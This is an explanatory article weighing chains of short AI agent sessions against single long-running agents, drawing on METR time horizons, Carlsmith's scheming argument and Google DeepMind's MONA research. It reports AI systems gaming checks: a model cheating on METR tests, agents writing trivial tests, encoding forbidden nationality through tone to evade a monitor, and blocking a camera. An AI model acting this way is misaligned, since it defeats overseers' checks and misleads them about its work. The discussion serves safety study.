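# Building long projects from short AI agent sessions linked by handoffs

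## Sessions, handoffs and what "long-horizon" means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or searching the web, and the software carries it out and shows the model the result. This repeats until the model judges the work finished. Companies have begun to give agents projects that would take a skilled person weeks. They can give the whole project to a single agent that works for days, or they can split it into short sessions, each with a bounded task, and pass the work between sessions through notes, files or a human reviewer. Some safety researchers favour short sessions because they expect them to be easier to check and less likely to involve an AI with long-range aims of its own. Others doubt that weeks of work can be split into so many pieces, or that splitting it makes the system as a whole any safer.

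### Why long work needs carrying over

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each time it runs, the software has to send it the instructions, the conversation, and the commands and outputs so far. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at one time. Agents fill it quickly because every file they open and every error message they trigger is added to it.

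The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, stores the files, retries what fails and controls when a session starts and ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. It also lists measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute as an unsolved problem in the field.

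A long project outlasts more than the context window. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) defines a long-horizon setting as one where the length of the work, H, is much greater than each of four quantities: the context window C, the lifetime P of one running process, the interval A at which a person checks in, and the interval F between failures of some component. Anything the agent will need after crossing one of these limits has to be kept outside the context, in a file, a database or a person's memory.

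### Four ways across

The mildest remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarise what has happened, deletes the older text and lets the same agent carry on from the summary. Anything the summary omits is lost unless it is also saved in a file. Losing a rule the user gave at the start, which can happen this way, is called constraint loss.

A context reset goes further than compaction. The harness clears the context and starts a fresh agent that has only a handoff note and the project's files to work from. A session is one bounded run of an agent, from a fresh context to a result or a handoff, and a handoff is the passing of unfinished work from one session to the next. By these definitions, a context reset ends a session but compaction does not. Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce leave little of the procedure to the agent's discretion. Their harness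 does not let a session end until the agent has written its state file. The next session reads that file, then the answers the person in charge has given so far, the plan, the open unknowns and the cards of running experiments. If a running journal is newer than the state file, the journal takes precedence.

With subagents, an orchestrator (usually a model itself) splits up the work and assigns the pieces. Each subagent starts with a fresh context, does its piece and reports back. The orchestrator sees only the report, so its own context window fills slowly. The Salesforce orchestrator may read at most forty lines of any log, and each of its workers gets a single file with the task, the goal, the files to read, the constraints and what to return. The orchestrator and a worker can also exchange messages while the worker is still working. After three workers in a row failed to find out why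 a training run was stuck at 958 seconds per step, the orchestrator had one worker log its results after every trial and sent it new directions every thirty minutes. The time fell to 180 seconds per step within one session.

A person can also link the sessions by reading the result of one, deciding what should come next and writing the task for a new one. The new session inherits the files, including any mistakes in them, but its instructions come from someone who was outside the earlier session's context.

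| Way of carrying work over | Who writes the handoff | Who reads it | Where the next context gets its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The agent | The same agent | The summary, plus any original instructions the harness keeps |
| Context reset with a note | The outgoing session | A fresh agent | The note and the project's files |
| Subagents that report back | The orchestrator going out, the subagent coming back | The subagent, then the orchestrator | The orchestrator's brief |
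| Human review | The session reports; a person writes the next task | The person, then a fresh agent | The person, afresh each time |

Working systems mix these. Nijkamp and colleagues describe a ten-day campaign in which their agent reproduced a published reinforcement learning result while a person checked in once a day. The harness woke the orchestrator 211 times and reset its context 47 times, and the orchestrator sent work to 438 worker sessions. The agent escalated 25 questions to the person, nine of them about decisions reserved for that person. From outside, all of this looks like one agent working for ten days. This is a single campaign reported by its own builders, who call it an existence proof rather than a benchmark. The underlying point hardly depends on the experiment, though, because any agent that runs past the end of its context window is already a series of contexts with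 something joining them.

The choice between one long-running agent and many short sessions is less stark than it sounds. Setups differ in who writes the handoff, who reads it, and whether anyone restates the goal. An agent that compacts its own context writes its own future instructions, and usually nobody else reads them. When a person issues every task, they restate the goal each time, so the agent doesn't rely only on its own instructions. The Salesforce agent falls between these cases. It rereads the person's earlier decisions each time it wakes, so its instructions come from a person, but one who gave them only once. Before large experiments, a separate AI session with no memory of the conversation also reads the plan and the evidence.

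### Task, context, session, episode

People use "long-horizon" for several largely unrelated kinds of length. One is the amount of work in a task, which Chen and colleagues measure by the decisions or actions it requires and other researchers measure by the hours a skilled person would need. Another is elapsed time. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery, so the project takes most of a month but involves little work.

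Context length is a property of the model, but whoever sets up the harness chooses the session length, so the two can vary independently. A harness can carry a very long task through a small context window if it compresses earlier work into short enough summaries. Even a model with a very large window has no information from earlier sessions if each session starts blank.

Training episodes occur earlier in a model's life, when developers let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which the model earns that score, or reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The "intuitive" episode is whatever natural unit the developer rewards at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized" episode is the span over which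 training pressures the model to care about consequences. If the adjustments respond only to consequences in the ten minutes after an action, training will not correct the model for ignoring later ones.

The period a developer calls an episode need not match the period over which training pushes the model to seek reward. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, where the developer treats each day as an episode. Policy gradients, a basic training method, teaches the agent to take the point, as it should if training only pushes the agent to seek reward within the day. But in experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith discusses, agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, although Q-learning on its face ignores reward from later episodes.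 A developer who trains a model on two-hour tasks therefore cannot assume that it cares only about what happens within those two hours. A model trained on week-long episodes also keeps whatever goals it acquired when it is given a two-hour job.

Safety researchers care about this because of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training or testing as a means to gain power later. Scheming requires a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes after the training episode ends. Carlsmith thinks that deliberately training models to optimise over long horizons makes such goals more likely, while training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk. He put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that developers train with standard methods on long real-world tasks. The hope is that short-horizon systems can do long work without that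 kind of training.

### How long a task agents can finish

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays experienced engineers to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve p(t), the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours. The 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5, and the stricter 80% horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.8.

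The figure does not measure how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. "Half the time" is also an average across tasks, and an agent's reliability can vary widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

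In the spring of 2025, the longest time horizon was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that it had too few long tasks to measure horizons above that reliably. METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in its suite that January, 31 of them eight hours or longer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that five were 16 hours or longer. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden answers, cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. The model's measured horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR did not endorse any of the values.

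On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The newest figure comes from press accounts of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is very uncertain because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions barely changed the doubling times, but a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If a working week is 40 hours, an error of that size would put the horizon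 anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

METR's long tasks also lean towards work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents manage on real research work. Faisal reports Naam's figures for the horizon at 80% success as about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of that gap may arise because employees delegate harder tasks as models improve. But the gap is too large to ignore, and a benchmark horizon is best read as an upper limit for tidy, checkable work.

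### A project of 120 hours

Suppose a company wants to move its billing system to a new database, a project that would take a skilled person 120 hours, or three working weeks. A standing rule forbids anyone from touching live customer records before the final step. Splitting the project into 60 two-hour sessions, run one after another, makes a chain with 59 handoffs. The two hours are the time a skilled person would need, so an agent may finish a session much sooner.

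The whole project is three times as long as a one-week horizon, while each piece is only a twentieth as long as that horizon. The pieces may still depend on one another, though. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a crowd could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The billing project includes both kinds of work. People new to the project could convert the report templates independently, but the work in session 40 may depend on an oddity in the old data that was found in session 3.

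Agents often fail at two-hour pieces too. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures. They complete 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours to 120 in a little under six months, and during 2027 one long-running agent could be finishing about half of 120-hour projects, at least where a program can check the result.

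## The case for chains of short sessions

Advocates of short sessions argue, mostly on safety grounds, for splitting a three-week project into sixty pieces even if one agent may soon be able to finish it alone. They think people can get long projects done without building an AI that has the long-range goals scheming requires. The AI proposes or carries out one step, a person or a program judges it, and the long-range aim stays with the judge.

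### Recognising a good step

Carlsmith grants that there is strong pressure to build AI with long-term goals. Companies want AI that works towards outcomes such as a year's profit, and even training a model to be harmless involves distant outcomes, since a developer wants it to refuse to help build a bomb that won't go off for a decade. But he thinks much of the research that would make AI safer doesn't need a model with such goals. Models can draft papers, run short experiments, find bugs and test security in stretches brief enough for people to supervise.

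Other work may be both long and beyond what people can do unaided. Carlsmith's example is someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and doesn't know how. A capable AI could write a plan and then suggest new steps as circumstances change. His argument has four steps:

1. The AI seeks only the reward that the person gives for the proposal in front of them, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of the reward.
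2. The person can't come up with good steps but can recognise them.
3. The AI's best way to earn reward is therefore to propose steps that really do lead towards the billion dollars.
4. By taking those steps, the person reaches a goal they couldn't have reached alone.

Carlsmith argues that an AI can steer a year of work towards such a narrow outcome without being the dangerous kind of long-range optimiser, because it plans for the future only in the ways its supervisor rewards. Its own goal is the reward for today's proposal, even when the plan covers a year.

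He adds that such an AI may be better thought of as a "succession of distinct agents" than as one agent that lasts the year. The agent that writes January's proposal gains nothing from February's reward, so it has no reason to make January's plan weaker just to have more room in February. The person who reads both proposals provides the continuity.

A chain of sessions looks much like this, but clearing the context every two hours leaves the model's trained goals unchanged, so it doesn't by itself produce a succession of agents in Carlsmith's sense.

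Carlsmith lists four reasons someone might accept all this and remain pessimistic:

- Some tasks that safety depends on may be too hard for people even to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, gives the example of building steerable nanotechnology.
- Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to build one that seeks only short-term reward.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term AI into a dangerous long-term optimiser. Carlsmith says this worry is correct.
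- The method may not compete with training long-horizon optimisers directly.

Carlsmith calls all four concerns fair but still thinks the short-horizon route is quite a bit safer than building an AI with long-term goals, partly because of how it fails. If the AI can talk its supervisor into rewarding bad plans, the supervisor gets plans that look good and don't work, rather than plans for a takeover. But that reassurance depends on the first step of the argument, and the second ground for pessimism is a doubt about that step. The billion-dollar case is also a thought experiment, which he offers only to show how his reasoning works.

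### Leaving strategy to people

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Leaders of companies and countries have long-term goals, because nobody can assess a leader's strategy with confidence until it has been carried out.

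Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. They doubt that it would beat people who use short-term AI, and they compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that humanity could lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were the sole powerful AIs in several key domains.

They expect extra intelligence to help less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over days, but its advantage shrinks further out because the weather becomes unpredictable. They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this was the weakest part of the essay. Executives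 also draw on experience and abilities that such tests don't capture, and he took their high pay as some evidence that their ability matters a great deal.

Barak and Edelman's argument about training has held up less well. They argued that if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward at the end falls exponentially with the number of steps. At a 1% risk per step, an agent would finish a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. They wrote in late 2022, when reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, had had little success outside games. The time horizons METR measures have since grown from minutes to many hours, so this obstacle has not kept agents to short tasks.

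Their definition of "short-term" is also broad enough to include winning a chess game or writing software to a specification. They reserve "long-term" for goals on the scale of running a country or taking over the world. By that standard, the whole 120-hour billing project is short-term. Their argument supports keeping company strategy in human hands, but it doesn't support choosing sixty two-hour sessions over one agent that migrates the database in three weeks.

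Eric Drexler's version sets tighter limits on each piece of work. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2019), he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than as one agent. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system, for example, could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job ends with the translated text. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, gathering resources or protecting itself would only make it worse at translating.

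Larger projects combine AI services. In Drexler's example of cancer research, different systems would automate different tasks while people kept control of spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. He accepted that competition would push people to let AI make fast decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But strategic decisions leave time to think, and he argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

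Drexler expected specialised systems to do specialised jobs. Developers instead built general models, which they narrow to a task with instructions and some extra training. The same model can convert a billing table in session 12 and draft the company's five-year plan in session 13, so the limits on a session come largely from its instructions and its harness. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) still argues that intuitions about intelligence mislead people because they come from minds that evolved. Even if he is right about each service, the organisations or AI agents that employ the services might well seek power, as he conceded in 2019.

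### Answering large questions through small ones

Christiano developed much of the theory for building long projects from small pieces. In 2014 he proposed "approval-directed" agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. He later suggested that a person with many copies of a limited AI assistant could break a hard question into easier ones, give those to the copies and combine their answers. Developers could then train a stronger assistant to match the result and repeat the process.

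Ought, a research nonprofit, studied whether thinking can be divided this way, under the name factored cognition. It used people in place of AI assistants and gave each person only a small part of a problem. In an experiment it published in 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. They caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was sound, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

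Programmers tried something closer to a chain of sessions, called "relay programming", in which each person worked on a hard problem for about ten minutes and left notes for the next. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document of failed attempts and spent his whole turn reading it. He made the most progress when an earlier programmer had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A model can read ten pages in seconds, so it would not lose its turn in the same way, but it would still have to work out what to do next if the notes didn't include a clear next step.

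### Training for the next step only

Short sessions limit what an agent does when deployed, but Carlsmith's argument also needs a model that seeks only near-term reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a way to train such a model, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*).

The method targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would raise the reward on its own. In the billing project, an agent could write weak tests in session 3 so that poor code would pass them in session 40.

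Ordinary RL trains a model to maximise the reward for its current action plus the expected total of all later rewards, so it can learn to set up a reward many steps ahead. MONA replaces the expected later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to take actions that help later, but only when the overseer can see why they should.

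The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, giving both exactly the same feedback in each:

- **Code with self-written tests.** A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial, so its score was high and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower in training and wrote better code.
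- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary RL taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described the same thin finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and as a cause for concern for an English one, and the monitor hardly ever penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model's did not.
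- **A camera in a grid world.** A simple agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once one box went in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The loan test most resembles a chain of sessions because the rewritten application works as a handoff note. The first step used it to pass on information the rules forbade, in wording that the check on the note didn't catch.

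In another loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with a measured result. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scored the copy's decision. The trained model learned to sway the copy through tone, and the hacking came back. A company would create the same incentive if it trained a model by scoring each session on how later ones turned out. Training on a reward for the whole project, passed back through all sixty sessions, would also do so, no matter how often the harness cleared the context.

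This evidence is narrow, because both language-model environments had only two steps and the longer test was a toy. Farquhar and colleagues also list problems that MONA does not solve. A model can still cheat within one step, for example by writing code that checks which test it faces and returns the expected answer. It may also keep goals it acquired elsewhere, because MONA removes an incentive to hack but does not guarantee that the model won't. The method may reduce performance too. AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 in Go looked like a blunder to top players at first, so it would be hard to learn from an overseer's approval. For these reasons the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and would rather improve monitoring of them. They developed it for AI whose strategies people can no longer follow.

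Good approval may also be hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's released data that a neural network in the camera environment hacked 91.5% of the time under ordinary RL. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned classifier. In his best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes the low rate to short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well learned approval would work at full scale.

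In his reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano raised a commercial problem with this kind of training. A company can judge an AI's code by reading it along with the AI's explanation, or by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. The company usually learns more by running the code, but this also rewards code that hides trouble or fakes user reports. If the company discovers the tampering months later and trains against it, the model may learn to avoid only the tampering that people eventually catch, in which case short tasks would have produced a model with long-term goals. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that such tampering becomes a significant problem. He still agreed that narrow systems and careful checking could delay fatal alignment failures considerably, though not indefinitely.

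### What the position needs

The case for chains depends partly on whether the project can be split into pieces that a fresh session can finish. Some evidence from human programmers is encouraging, as Aghayi and LaToza studied programming divided into very small tasks and found no significant difference in code quality. But only part of the billing project can be divided this way.

Someone also has to be able to judge each piece of work when it arrives. Carlsmith's second step depends on this, and so does MONA, where all the foresight comes from the overseer's approval. Checking a table against the original is easy, but judging an early design decision is much harder when its faults only appear in session 40. Checks can work extremely well where a program can apply them, and one chain has worked through more than a million steps of a puzzle without an error.

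Finally, each handoff has to lose little, including the reasons for earlier choices and rules such as the ban on touching live customer records.

Shorter sessions are easier to check but require more handoffs. Farquhar and colleagues advise shrinking each step until the overseer can evaluate it accurately. If that meant half-hour sessions for the billing project, the company would have 240 sessions, with 239 handoffs instead of 59.

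## The case for one long-running agent

Supporters of a single long-running agent think every handoff loses something the project needs. An agent that has worked on a job for a hundred hours has seen why the work looks the way it does, while a new session has to guess the reasons from a note. Supporters also expect agents to do better work when they choose their own next step instead of stopping for instructions, and they expect customers to prefer such agents.

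### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer called Devin. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes an orchestrator that splits up the job of cloning the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent is assigned a moving background with green pipes, and another a bird that the player can move up and down. The first misreads its brief and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

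Yan thinks sending each subagent the original request isn't enough. By the time an agent divides up a real task, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and looked at some files, and any of those details can change what the task means. His first principle is therefore that agents should share their full traces, the whole record of what each one did and saw. But two subagents with the same history can still return a bird and a background in clashing styles, because neither sees the other at work. His second principle is that every action involves decisions the instructions left open, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. Yan would rule out by default any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that follows both is one agent working in one continuous context.

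The billing project involves many such decisions. In session 12, the agent might convert the subscription table and treat a blank end date as "still active". In session 31, the agent writing the program that sends invoices might treat a blank end date as an error and skip the customer. Both pieces of code could pass their own tests. The handoff note may never mention blank dates, because nothing in session 12 indicated that the agent had made a decision about them.

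Yan's evidence is Cognition's experience of building Devin, and one of his cases closely resembles a handoff. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file from that description. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, one model more often chose and made the edit.

A defender of chains can answer that the Flappy Bird job failed because two agents worked at the same time. In a chain, session 31 can open the code from session 12 and see how it handles blank dates. That is a reasonable answer, but code doesn't record why session 12 made a choice or what it tried first, and session 31 has to think to look at it.

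Yan's design also depends on summaries, much as a chain of sessions depends on its notes. For jobs that overflow the context window, he proposed using a separate model to compress the history into key details and decisions, a step he called "hard to get right". His argument would be much weaker if sessions working from notes and files contradicted earlier decisions no more often than a single agent that had compacted its context as many times as the sessions had handed off work.

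Cognition has since changed its position in part. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (Cognition, 2026) announced that Devin could split a large task among other Devins, each with its own machine and a clean context, because in one long session "context accumulates, focus degrades" and the quality of each piece suffers. The coordinating Devin can read the others' full traces, as Yan's first principle recommends. A month later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that few people had adopted swarms of agents that write code in parallel, but that extra agents help when only one of them makes the changes.

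Yan's best example is evidence against sharing context. Devin Review, an agent that checks Devin's code, finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that it works best with none of the coding agent's history. Yan attributes this partly to context rot, in which models make worse decisions as their context fills up, because the coding agent is carrying hours of commands and false starts. The reviewer may also question an instruction that the coding agent simply followed. The coding agent still needs its wider context to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on, or it may go against what the user asked for. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Still, a fresh session seems to help with checking work, so the case for continuity rests on the agent that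 makes the changes.

Cognition also uses a Devin to manage other agents on work that would take a week, and it has run into handoff failures despite having good reason to fix them. The managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they had barely read, and they acted as if the agents under them had seen everything they had. Agents also didn't pass messages to one another through the manager until engineers worked on the problem. Yan lists as unsolved how to get one agent's discovery to the others whose work it affects.

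Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, still puts great value on long runs. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he recalls that earlier models stayed on task for an hour at most, whereas Claude Fable 5 once worked for eight hours while he slept. An earlier model had finished a database migration but left subtle bugs in it. On a migration that earlier models had failed at, Fable 5 first stated the invariants (conditions that must stay true throughout) and then kept to them. This is an anecdote in marketing by Anthropic, which sells the model. It also lends some support to chains of sessions, because a list of invariants puts unstated decisions into text that a handoff note can include.

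### Learning on the job

Some of what a good worker knows is too vague to list. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no instructions could be good enough, yet instructions are the only way users can teach a model.

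When Patel co-writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. They improve after he rewrites a paragraph and shows the model his version, but the next session starts without any of that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often reverse an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary written when the context was compacted left out the reason for it. He expects text summaries to work even less well outside software, where more of the skill is hard to put into words.

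Similarly, a single long-running agent on the billing project would have a feel by the third week for which oddities in the old data are mistakes and which ones some customer depends on. A chain of short sessions would replace the agent sixty times, so no agent would work on the project long enough to develop that feel.

The Claude Code example weakens the case for a long-running agent, though, because that loss happened inside one, at a compaction. Patel's argument supports having fewer breaks in either design. A defender of chains would also dispute that the knowledge can't be passed on, since a session could hand over examples, such as Patel's rewritten paragraphs, instead of a description of his style. If a fresh session with those examples wrote as well as one four paragraphs into the essay, the saxophone comparison would not hold for language models.

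The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thinks these differences are of degree and shrinking. He also doubted that a lack of on-the-job learning was what held models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they could not match a person given three hours of software work, which he attributed to their being bad agents or confused. The following year supported his view, as METR's time horizons kept lengthening without models learning on the job as people do. But METR's tasks are self-contained jobs that a newcomer can pick up, so they barely test the kind of knowledge Patel has in mind.

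Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that his own even-odds date was the end of 2028. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that AI companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that matching how well people learn on the job would take another five to ten years.

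The products so far mostly improve the notes. In October 2026 Cognition described a memory that lets Devin keep, across sessions, what it learns about how a user works, and a daily process called "dreaming" that improves the index of those memories. Anthropic (2026) promotes a similar process for its hosted agents. Engram, a startup whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, instead wants to put new knowledge into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

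If that works, it may help chains as much as it helps long-running agents. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool what they learn, so a new session would start with what other sessions had learned. But a person who read only the handoff note would then miss anything passed between sessions through the weights.

### Choosing the next step

When a person writes the task for every session, the AI is partly a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in 2011. Both work out which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought tools could be extremely useful and far safer than agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly because agents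 will be more intelligent.

Gwern argues that thinking well involves many small choices, such as which data to look at or how long to keep computing. A system that bases each choice on what it has just learned needs less data and computation than one that follows a fixed plan. In one toy problem he cites, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose an engineer knows that one of the last 100 changes to a program broke it. Testing the changes in order could take 100 tests, but repeatedly testing the middle of the range that contains the fault takes at most seven.

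Gwern also cites YouTube, which went from predicting the next video someone would watch to training its recommendations by reinforcement learning, so that the system took account of later effects. The lead researcher called the change the largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Supporters of long-running agents can cite this as a benefit of long-horizon training, but YouTube's approach is also a good example of the training that Carlsmith warns about.

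A defender of chains would object that a two-hour session acts, looks at the result and chooses what to do next, so it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The whole seven-step search fits inside one session, and only the choice of the next task goes to someone else. Gwern's argument applies most strongly to problems whose dependent steps take longer than one session, such as a fault that shows up only in an overnight run.

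Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool and sometimes beat it, because it can always choose to do nothing but give advice. By the same reasoning, a long-running agent should never do worse than a chain of short sessions, since it can stop whenever it likes, write a note and start afresh. But Gwern's proof assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help, and the extended version assumes that it can tell when its own context has become a hindrance. If a harness that clears the context on a fixed schedule beats the same model deciding for itself when to clear it, the second assumption is false.

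Developers have been leaving more decisions to the model. According to *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), one developer's account of two years of building such systems, better models need less structure around them, and developers now rely less on fixed "assembly lines", though they still split up complicated problems.

### Paying for results

Gwern's other argument is economic. He writes that people want to arrive without driving, not to get good directions from Google Maps. Likewise, a company with a billing problem wants a working system, and every time the agent stops to wait for a person, that system is delayed.

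He measures the delay with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people account for a fraction h of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than 1/h times faster. Suppose an agent finishes each of the sixty billing sessions in 15 minutes, and a person takes another 15 to read the result and write the next task, so the project takes 30 hours. An agent ten times as fast would cut that to 16.5 hours, and an infinitely fast one to 15. These figures assume that the person is always at their desk.

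People may also stop adding much as AI improves. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players won by choosing well among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the person on the other team, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Demand for longer runs is easy to find. *Long-running Agents* (2026) contrasts an agent that fixes a small bug in ten minutes with one that runs for ten hours and finishes a migration that had been waiting for six quarters. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk, explains that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

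All this assumes that the pauses do more harm than the mistakes they catch would. Gwern himself discusses Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran up huge losses before anyone could stop it, and says that no firm in that business could put many people in the loop and stay profitable. Chess is also a favorable case for removing people, because every game soon ends with a clear result, whereas a billing system can corrupt records for months before anyone complains.

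The delay in the calculation also comes from the person, not the session boundary. A program can check a handoff in seconds, and a long-running agent can stop for approval just as a chain can. Commercial pressure therefore discourages human checkpoints in both designs, but hardly discourages a chain that runs without them. This should worry safety advocates who like chains mainly because someone reads the work between sessions.

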